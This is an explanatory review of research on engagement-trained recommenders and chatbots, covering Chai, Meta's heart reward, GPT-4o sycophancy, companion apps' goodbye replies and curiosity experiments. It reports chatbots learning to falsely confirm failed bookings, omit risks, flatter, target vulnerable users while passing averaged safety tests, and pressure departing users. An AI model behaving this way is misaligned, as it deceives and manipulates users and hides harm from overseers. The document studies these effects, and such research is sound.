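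Later researchers have modelled users who can resist influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who clicks on everything drifts towards the opinions she is shown, while one who gradually cuts back drifts back to her original view. The paper concedes that this remedy is extreme, since she ends up leaving the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their preferences. If many people behave like this, manipulation reduces future use of the platform, and a long-run score would penalise it, as it does teasers in the lower rows of the table.

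Other researchers use language models to simulate users, as in *SimUSER* (2025), so they don't have to write a polarisation rule by hand. But a language model's reactions to a feed may not match a person's.

Field data are hard to interpret for a different reason. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a kind of content rarely shows it, so it never collects the clicks that would correct the mistake. The temporary change supplies those clicks, and the feed stays different afterwards because the recommender has updated its estimate, though the user's tastes may not have changed. If the woman's feed fills up with quarrels about job offers over several months, her clicks alone won't show whether the feed gave her a taste for them or found one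 she already had.

### Sparse returns and convenient proxies

Return visits are also a poor training signal in real systems, a problem the simulations mostly avoid. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does not train on return visits directly because they are sparse, arrive late, and can be only partly credited to any one recommendation.

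The Pinterest team looked for behaviour within a session that predicted later use. Among people who had barely used the site for two weeks, they tried to predict the 4% or so who would become regular users. Their model scored 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Saving images and following trails of related ones made regular use more likely, while shallow browsing made it less likely once the team allowed for how much each person had seen. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes also came back sooner, by a median of about 2.2 hours. The team then trained the ranking models to favour items that lead to deeper sessions. In one test, this raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%.

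This lets ordinary training approximate a long-run objective, but it relies on a correlation between visit length and returns. Someone with a free evening may both stay longer and return sooner, without the first causing the second. A teaser would lengthen her visit without changing how much free time she has, so it need not bring her back sooner. A chatbot trained on visit length because long visits predict returns would therefore favour teasers even in the bottom row of the table, where they reduce the number of messages the company receives.

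Pinterest had a milder version of this problem. It began penalising images that people opened and abandoned within a second, and overall results on the home feed improved. After measuring for longer, Pinterest found that retention was falling among less active users. Lowering the cut-off to half a second for that group removed the decline.

The noise matters less for larger companies and larger effects. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change in the return rate and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. By the standard formula, it needs about 3.8 million users in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 59.9%, but fewer than 400 to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. A large platform can detect both. Even a small company could detect the effect if teasers put people off as much as the table's third row assumes, provided it waited long enough for those people to leave.

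According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies' experiments typically last from three days to three months, and the participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Changes to content quality are among the exceptions. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that hold back low-quality posts, and found that the terms aimed at clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Clickbait resembles a teaser because the headline withholds what the reader wants until she clicks. Withholding is therefore probably one of these exceptions, so the 95% agreement at Netflix offers little reassurance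 here.

### Selection without foresight

The score used in training determines how far into the future a system's effects count during training. But companies also choose among finished systems, and that choice can reward effects that the training ignored.

Retraining on new data is a weaker process. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) explains that a model repeatedly retrained on data it has influenced can settle at a point where further retraining changes nothing, though that point may not be the best one available once the model's influence is counted. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that a learner that does account for its influence may push a population's average towards an extreme. This makes sense for a yes-or-no outcome, which is easiest to predict when nearly everyone does the same thing.

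Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection among learners can introduce such an incentive. In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. With γ set to zero, a learner should never cooperate, and under ordinary training almost none did. They then trained many learners side by side, regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, many learners cooperated. A learner that happened to cooperate in one round started the next a point ahead, so it scored well and was copied, even though no individual learner was optimising for future rounds.

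They repeated the comparison in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and satisfied users visit more. The score used for selection was accuracy in predicting clicks. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The selected recommenders changed users more than the ordinary ones did when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was lower. Krueger and his co-authors infer that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive, which suggests that tests on weak systems could miss it.

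A company that runs A/B tests does something similar by hand. Suppose it trains several versions of a chatbot, rewarding each only for its next response, and the versions happen to differ in how dependent they make users. If the company keeps the version with the best four-week retention, builds the next release from it and repeats this ten times, it could end up with a chatbot that fosters dependence even though no training signal rewarded that. By Sigerson and colleagues' count, platforms with more than ten million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of judging long-run effects from short tests may extend to changes in a chatbot's model or system prompt.

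This selection is slow, though. Learning which of two versions won gives at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning uses scores for a great many separate responses. Most tests also concern something else, such as a button or a price, and people weigh other considerations before a launch. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it. Influence that takes years to affect engagement would hardly show up in such a test.

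Krueger and his co-authors also tried a remedy called context swapping. They rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its own investment. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by randomly reassigning users to versions every day. A version that made people dependent would then gain no advantage, because the other versions would share the extra visits. But they would also share the losses when a version drove people away, so the company would lose the evidence that teasers make users leave.

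## What chatbots learned when trained on users' reactions

Companies have tuned chatbots on real users' reactions, and the results depended heavily on which reaction they rewarded. One company favoured replies that led users to send another message, and its users' conversations grew longer. After another company favoured replies that users marked with a heart, its chatbot began saying goodbye to people who had only just greeted it.

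### Rewarding another message

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned one of these chatbots to keep people talking. The company started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies dull.

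The team took its training signal from the app's logs. Under the main label, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and as bad if the conversation stopped there. Under a second label, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to ask for a different one. The team trained small reward models to predict these labels from the recent conversation. Whenever a user wrote, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one.

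This method, called best-of-N selection, trains only the reward model and leaves the chatbot unchanged. It also limits how far behaviour can shift. If one draft in a hundred contains a teaser, a set of four drafts will include one about 4% of the time, so users would see teasers in no more than about 4% of replies even if the reward model picked every one. Retraining the chatbot would remove that limit.

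Irvine and colleagues ran a thirty-day A/B test on new users, comparing three reward models with the same chatbot without selection.

| A reply counted as good if the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| wrote again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, with more training data and different settings, conversations grew by up to 70%.

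The first two rows of the table are relevant to OpenAI's claim that satisfied users return. Rewarding replies that led users to send another message made conversations much longer. Rewarding replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between them is suggestive, not decisive. The table doesn't support the idea that longer conversations drive people away, because retention also rose in the first row.

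A company that counts messages would still prefer the first label to the second. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of messages on day 30, assuming returning users start the same number of conversations. By that estimate, messages rise by 39% in the first row, 29% in the second and 52% in the third.

Irvine and colleagues do not say what the favoured replies were like. They may have been funnier, more flirtatious or full of questions. Under the main label, all of these count equally, and a reply that provokes "what do you mean?" or an angry complaint also gets full credit. Conversation length also depends on things unrelated to content. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. People who open this app mostly want to talk to a character, so the chatbot usually has no answer to withhold.

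The averages also leave out the longest conversations, which are the most relevant to dependence. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Such extreme cases make an average unstable, so the team counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. The length figures therefore would not have shown whether selection had made a small group of people talk to a character all day.

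### Long conversations and good ones

Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) found that the chatbot people talk to longest may not be the one they like best. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* describes their university team's entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that make small talk through its speakers. For each reply, a policy chose among proposals from up to 22 modules. The team randomly assigned each user to one of six policies. The policy with the longest conversations averaged 37.5 turns, counting each utterance by either side, and users rated it 2.86 out of 5. The best-rated policy scored 3.15 and averaged 30.3 turns. The team suspected that some long conversations came from frustrated users repeating themselves in the hope of a better response.

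This result is weak evidence against engagement metrics. The policy with the longest conversations was trained on users' ratings and received no reward for length. The team then compared the two leading policies twice more. Each time, the policy with longer conversations also had a slightly higher rating, though neither difference in ratings was statistically significant.

The first test also suggests why conversation length is hard to interpret. Under all six policies, users gave lower average ratings to conversations of 10 to 19 turns than to those with fewer than 10 or at least 40. Each average is based on only 30 to 70 ratings, and many users gave none. Still, the pattern makes sense if some people quickly get what they came for and others stay because they are enjoying themselves.

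Tang (2026), in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, built a university survey chatbot that learns from what users write back, rather than just whether they reply. It scores each answer for length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity, and uses the scores to choose its next type of question, adapting within a single conversation of 10 to 15 exchanges. Compared with versions that did not adapt, it offered validation ten times as often and asked for specifics 63% less, even though its scoring rewarded specific answers.

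Tang's test had only 20 conversations per condition, and it used a survey chatbot. Getting people to talk is the purpose of a survey chatbot, but not of one that gives advice. If the woman with the job offer writes more after being reassured than after being warned about the repayment clause, the same reward would favour reassuring her.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether these hearts could help train the chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether users would return. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and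 cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

About one reply in a thousand receives a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from the chatbot's logs, selected so that a tenth had hearts and the model had enough to learn from. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. Each version wrote several responses to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write responses like the highest-scoring one. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on the predicted chance of a heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

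In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the highest weight raised it by 28%. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies. The change in manner affected far more people. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% with no heart reward, 2.0% at the middle weight and 2.8% at the highest. Both heart-trained versions ended with a follow-up question about half as often as the version without the reward.

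In one example, a user greeted the chatbot in the middle of a conversation. The version without the heart reward asked how it could help, while a heart-trained version said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When users typed something unclear, the version with the highest weight on the heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

The explanation is that people often give hearts as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive a heart as the average reply. In many of those cases, the user was probably rewarding the pleasant conversation rather than the goodbye. A reward model trained on this data will still score goodbyes highly, and a chatbot can say goodbye at any point. A reply that closes with a question invites the user to continue, so it is less likely to appear at the end of a conversation,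 where hearts are common.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If they kept drawing hearts at twice the usual rate, two more goodbyes per hundred replies would raise the total by about 2%. The rest of the increase probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

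This is the strongest evidence in this area that a chatbot can learn a conversational habit from users' reactions. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, users were randomly assigned to them, and goodbyes became more common as the weight rose. The result also complicates the worry about engagement, because Meta chose hearts for predicting return visits, yet the chatbot learned to close conversations. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the heart-trained versions returned more often.

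The average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the middle weight and by 16% at the highest, so the goodbyes were not a sign of better answers. The heart reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and false replies.

### Thumbs-up and bad news

Users can give a thumbs-up at any point in a conversation, but it usually rewards a reply for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when bad news displeases people. They used language models to simulate both the users and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. A small Llama 3 chatbot, already safety-trained by its developer, talked with these users for one or two exchanges at a time. The researchers then trained it to make replies that got good reactions more likely and those that got bad reactions less likely, and repeated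 the cycle.

In one setting, the chatbot learned to do something close to withholding information. A user asks it to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot told them about the error, and after training it rarely did. Instead, it sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, sometimes questioned whether the trip was a good idea (for example, because of the weather), and sometimes asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

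Asking for more details keeps the user's question open, but the reward favoured any reply that avoided the bad news, whether or not it prolonged the conversation. The false confirmation is a clearer case of false resolution, because the traveller stops looking for a ticket even though she does not have one.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. The researchers concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the remaining two settings, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour and to agree with political views, however extreme.

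Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sound advice. Background details about each user, such as signs of gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot, hinted at which group the user belonged to. After training, the chatbot gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to nearly everyone else. It still did so when the background details did not say outright that the 2% were gullible.

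That makes averages unreliable as a safety check. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. A chatbot that kept users uncertain and arguing only when the tactic worked on them could also pass, and a company that looked at average conversation length might notice very little.

The remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which at one point made up three quarters of the training data. In the therapy-like setting, this improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about the ticket but began steering users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to catch.

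As in the simulations of feeds, the researchers decided how the users would react, so the results can't show how many real users reward a chatbot for the wrong things. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, because a few such users may be enough. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but training was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better method would produce over a longer horizon.

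### Real thumbs in the GPT-4o update

Less than six months later, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from real users to GPT-4o's training, and the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the combined changes in the update weakened that signal's influence. This suggests that the user feedback did damage partly by displacing the older signal. Meta had a similar problem, with helpfulness falling when it raised the weight on hearts.

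OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user added to the sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot also needed information about its users to identify which ones to target, but OpenAI does not say that its update targeted particular users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's checks before launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Its A/B tests consider thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks were also part of the training signal, so if a model learned to please people at the moment they clicked, a test that counted those clicks would make it look better. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change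 over time.

A company that both trains and tests a chatbot on users' approval can miss the harm. OpenAI reports that its model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, but it doesn't report that conversations grew longer or that the model left questions unanswered. Researchers have had to test on people whether flattery makes them more certain or more likely to return.

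### Needless questions without an engagement reward

A chatbot can also pick up a habit of asking needless questions even when nobody rewards it for engagement. The AI developer Reflection describes a case in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection built Beam, a large open-weight model, by training two specialist models, one of them for conversational behaviour, and then teaching a single model to imitate both.

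Reflection wanted that specialist to work well with users on practical tasks, such as customer service and personal assistance, so it included exercises with a simulated user. The simulated user sometimes left out necessary information at the start, and some tasks explicitly required the model to ask for it. After this training, the model began asking follow-up and clarifying questions in other conversations, even when it already had enough information to answer.

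Reflection corrected this through the reward it used for ordinary conversation. A reward model compared each answer with a reference answer on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. The training conversations stopped after the user's first message, so the model could not increase its reward by getting the user to reply. Reflection also penalised long answers.

Reflection then added two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalised withholding content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason. Reflection compared the graders' flags with human judgements to decide how much weight to give each. It then multiplied the preference score by both penalty factors, so good writing elsewhere in an answer could not easily make up for a penalty. For example, using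 invented numbers, an answer with a preference score of 0.8 and penalty factors of 0.7 and 0.5 would receive a reward of 0.28.

Reflection needed both graders because a model penalised only for follow-up questions could drop them and still leave out information, while one penalised only for withholding content could answer fully and then add three questions. A teaser should trigger both penalties, because it adds an unnecessary line and hides something useful. Reflection says that the penalties reduced the needless questions and clarifications, but it gives no figures.

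Beam's training did not reward conversation length or return visits, yet it produced much the same annoyance as in complaints like Systrom's about the "little question" at the end of an answer. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) shows that an attacker can make models stall with repeated clarifying questions. It does not show that engagement training makes them do so.

### Which habits a signal can spread

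| Source | Signal | How it affected the system | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | The user writes again | Choice among four drafts | Longer conversations; content of replies not described |
| Serban and colleagues | Rating of the whole conversation | Trained a policy to choose among modules | More generic replies; longest conversations in two of three tests |
| Tang | Length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity of the user's answer | Choice of the next question type | More validation, fewer requests for specifics |
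| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Retraining with a reward model | Warmer tone, more goodbyes, fewer follow-up questions |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs | Repeated retraining | Lies, omitted bad news, harmful encouragement |
| OpenAI | Real thumbs, alongside other changes | Extra reward during retraining | More sycophancy |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Tasks with a simulated user | Retraining | Needless questions in other conversations |

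Only Chai directly rewarded its chatbot for getting another message from the user, and that chatbot was built for entertainment. None of these developers ran the most direct test of the worry, which would be to take a chatbot that answers factual questions, retrain it to get users to write again, and check whether it starts leaving things out.

Reflection's work on Beam offers a way to think about what such a test would find. Suppose that a share π of a model's drafts have some habit, such as closing with a question. Suppose also that those drafts score g standard deviations higher than the model's other drafts for the same prompt. Reflection describes how common the habit is by its log-odds, L = ln[π/(1 − π)], and estimates that during reinforcement learning this changes at the rate

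dL/dt ≈ 2k × g × π(1 − π)

Here k is a constant for the training method. The habit spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was if g is close to zero. Reflection measured π and g before reinforcement learning began and could then predict whether a bad habit would grow or shrink under different rewards.

The equation implies that rare habits spread slowly at first, because training has few examples of them to reward. If a chatbot closes with a question in 20% of its drafts and withholds an important fact in 1%, and both habits give the same advantage, the equation predicts that withholding would take about 17 times as long to reach half of all drafts. Rewarding the chatbot when users send another message would therefore probably make its closing questions more common long before it taught the chatbot to hide a repayment clause. If the developer's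 example answers had included many closing questions, there would be even more of them to reward.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this delay. Their chatbot behaved well in almost every setting before training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers think training reinforced small changes in wording that users liked slightly better. A chatbot could learn to withhold information in the same gradual way, with its answers becoming a little vaguer each time and never containing an obvious teaser.

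Either way, rewarding a chatbot for getting another message would make withholding more common only if users were more likely to reply to an incomplete answer. The woman with the job offer might ask about the catch, or she might close the app and search for it elsewhere. Experiments on curiosity and interrupted information can test which people tend to do.

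## Experiments on whether withheld information holds attention

In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity starts when someone notices a particular thing she doesn't know, which he called an information gap. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, describe curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that have caught a person's attention. They add that people also want information because it may help with a decision or be pleasant to think about. People also avoid news they expect to be unpleasant to think about.

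If a chatbot tells the woman with the job offer that letters like hers often contain a catch, she realizes she is missing information that would help her decide. But that information is probably bad news, and if she badly wants the job, she may prefer not to hear it.

The size of the gap should matter too. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject may find it too daunting to start, and someone who knows nearly all of it has little left to find out. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) cites a trivia experiment in which people were most curious when they thought their answer had about a 50% chance of being right. In *Curiosity*, Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues report ten experiments in which people who had answered a question correctly lost nearly all their curiosity once they learned they were right.

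*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* reports a more direct test in two experiments, each of which followed a pilot study with about 300 people. Participants took a short quiz on each chapter of an article, then chose whether to read or skip the chapter. Those who saw that they had got only a third of the answers right were more likely to read the chapter than those who saw no score.

On this account, a chatbot could best hold the woman's attention by giving her most of the answer and leaving out one identifiable piece. Mentioning a catch on the last page should work better than saying there is much more to consider.

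### Headlines that leave something out

Publishers have tested this idea on a large scale. Upworthy, an American site known for its headlines, showed visitors different headlines for the same story and kept whichever drew the most clicks. One early success, with 17 million views, was a video whose original title gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family. The staff retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 of the site's experiments from 2013 to 2015.

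Smaller studies had disagreed about whether curiosity headlines work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier results comparing them with headlines that summarise the story. Three favoured the summaries, two favoured the curiosity headlines and four showed no clear difference. In *The curiosity effect*, for example, readers of nine local newspaper sites more often chose the summaries.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the studies disagreed because a headline can leave out too much or too little. They scored each Upworthy headline from 0 to 5 for concreteness, using published ratings of single words, in which "tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62. They gave the names of people, places and organisations a 5. The scores correlated at 0.61 with the judgements of 176 people. They then compared, in 8,977 tests, headlines that had run with the same story and picture.

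In the tests with the vaguest headlines, the more concrete version did better, with a predicted click rate of 0.91% compared with 0.86%. In the tests with the most concrete headlines, the vaguer version did better, by 1.17% to 1.06%. Concreteness made no detectable difference in between. Adding detail helped in a range covering about 9% of the tests, while removing it helped in a range covering 51%. So even a site known for clickbait more often gave away too much than too little, at least for its own readers, who may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines.

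These effects are small. Among the most concrete headlines, the vaguer one gained 11 more clicks per 10,000 views. That is an increase of about 10%, several times the 2.3% that *Negativity drives online news consumption* found for adding one negative word to an Upworthy headline. But results from one site may not hold on others. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found no average effect of negative wording in tests on 398 news platforms.

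Concreteness is also an indirect measure of withholding. A headline with fewer names may be easier to read, and *Reading dies in complexity* found that simpler headlines drew more clicks at both the *Washington Post* and Upworthy. The Upworthy Research Archive team (2024) found signs that the site's software had not properly randomised some tests, possibly 22%. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* places the fault between June 2013 and January 2014. When researchers repeated their analyses, no published finding changed materially.

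### Writers who earn more for clicks

The headline tests show how readers respond when information is missing. Serra-Garcia (2025), in *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, also tested whether rewarding writers for attracting attention makes them leave information out. She hired 149 freelance writers, who produced 595 short summaries of research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. All worked from the same kind of source material and could earn a $5 bonus. Some would earn it if a reader correctly answered questions about the research, some if a reader chose to read more, and some if a reader expected the summary to be among the most shared.

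Writers rewarded for clicks made no more factual errors than those rewarded for informing people. But they included fewer accurate details about the research, especially its methods, and added material that made the topic feel relevant to the reader. The share of readers who clicked for more rose from 20% to 25%. Those who clicked received the full source material and learned more from it.

Most readers didn't click. Among people who saw only the summaries, attention incentives of either kind lowered knowledge by six or seven percentage points. Readers of the clickbait summaries were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended what the research had only suggested. The average loss of knowledge across all readers was small, because the extra clicks made up for much of it.

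This result matters for chatbots because some users ignore a teaser and leave without learning what it withholds. If a teaser makes five more users in a hundred stay to ask about the catch, those who leave still don't know about the repayment clause. Some of them will sign, which is false resolution even though the chatbot told them nothing untrue.

Serra-Garcia also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 360 summaries with different objectives. The summaries resembled the freelancers' in content and in their effect on readers. So a developer can get a model to leave information out by giving it a goal in the prompt, without training it on engagement.

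### What companion apps say when users leave

A chatbot can also withhold something when the user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues studied this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), using apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They held short conversations with six apps, said goodbye 200 times on each, and classified the replies.

PolyBuzz used manipulative replies after 59% of goodbyes, Talkie after 57%, Replika after 31%, Character.ai after 26.5% and Chai after 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used them. Of the manipulative replies, 34% complained that the user was leaving too soon, 21% suggested that the chatbot would suffer, 20% pressed for an answer, 16% hinted at something the user would miss, 13% described holding the user back and 3% ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than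 one tactic.

The hint is the only one of these tactics that depends on withheld information, and it was fairly rare. Those percentages work out to about 58 hints per 1,000 goodbyes across the five apps. Only about a quarter of users said goodbye in a preliminary study of three apps, so a hint might follow one or two of every hundred departures.

The audit can't show what produced the replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it was training, a developer's prompt or something else. Chai, which had earlier selected replies to get another message from the user, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps. Engagement training could still be a cause, since Chai's models had probably changed since 2023 and the apps differed in many other ways. Some of the replies also read like imitations of fiction, such as one in which the character grabs the user's arm.

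To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion chatbot on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a prewritten goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could either leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines results from both experiments.

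| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

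Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint worked best by a wide margin and is the basis for the paper's claim that such replies can increase messages up to 14-fold. In absolute terms, it added a little over three messages and 82 seconds. The messages averaged about five words each.

People who saw the hint reported more curiosity, which statistically accounted for part of its effect. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick complaint and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Everyone who answered the hint showed curiosity, often by asking what it referred to. Across the five tactics, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

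The curiosity scores have a weakness: people gave them after the conversation ended, so someone who had just sent four more messages might conclude that she must have been curious. A further experiment with 1,160 people has the same weakness but makes the curiosity explanation more convincing. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and did not change enjoyment. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

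"One more thing" is an extremely vague hint, so its success seems to contradict the headline results. It probably works because finding out what was withheld takes so little effort. The user can get the single promised remark by typing "what?", whereas a reader who clicks on a vague headline has to leave the page for an article of unknown length.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of withholding information. The neutral farewell left nothing to respond to, so any line that invited a reply would probably have produced part of the increase. The other four tactics give a rough idea of how large that part is, since they also invite a reply and drew between one and two messages. A better comparison would be a chatbot that gave its extra information immediately instead of hinting at it. The participants were also paid volunteers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to,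 and people who actually need to leave might be harder to keep in the conversation.

### Long routes and complete answers

A chatbot can also delay an answer by asking questions. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, had 24 people use two versions of GPT-4. One answered immediately. The other had to ask exactly three, five or seven follow-up questions first, whether or not it needed more information. The researchers chose some initial questions that people like to talk over, such as what to do when feeling lost in life, and some plain ones, such as what a newsstand is.

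For the questions people like to talk over, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.6 when the answer came immediately, 3.4 when it came after three questions, 3.6 after five and 4.3 after seven. For the plain questions, it was 4.4 for an immediate answer and between 4.1 and 4.2 for delayed ones. Outside raters who read the conversations saw little difference in quality. They scored helpfulness at about 4 in every condition but found the longest conversations on open-ended questions more repetitive.

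Each of these averages for the delayed answers comes from only 9 to 15 conversations, so the rise at seven questions could be chance. If the rise is real, users felt better served when the chatbot asked more questions first, even though outsiders considered the answer no better. In that case, a company couldn't tell from satisfaction scores that its chatbot was asking needless questions. But the participants had agreed to finish the task, so the experiment can't show how many people would have given up. Ten or more questions tired people out in pilot sessions.

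Another possible disadvantage of complete answers is dullness. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question, then scored a matched sample of 3,600 for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and memorable expression. Answers with higher scores for emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to rank higher, while those with more explicit reasoning tended to rank very slightly lower.

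This evidence is observational, and Zhang and colleagues describe the results as associations, not effects. A well-known writer, for example, may attract more votes and also write with more feeling. Votes, like thumbs-up clicks, also don't show whether anyone stayed. An answer with little explicit reasoning doesn't necessarily leave anything out, because a one-line joke can contain the whole answer. The comparison therefore suggests that a system optimised for votes would learn to write vividly before it learned to withhold information.

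When Zhang and colleagues asked language models to write for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation, which was the opposite of what the votes favoured. GPT-3.5 had left information out in Serra-Garcia's test, where one goal was to make people want to read more, so the wording of the goal seems to matter a great deal. Completeness doesn't obviously put people off, since 100 annotators preferred the models' unedited answers to matched human ones in 60% of comparisons.

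### Minutes and weeks

Curiosity seems to fade quickly. Molnar and Golman (2024), in *Impatience for information*, argue that an immediate answer tempts people, but that they may want it less if they have to wait. *Urges now, interests later* reports that people also tend to favor information that satisfies an immediate urge over things they find more interesting but keep putting off. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, found that people underestimate how strongly information of no practical use will attract them.

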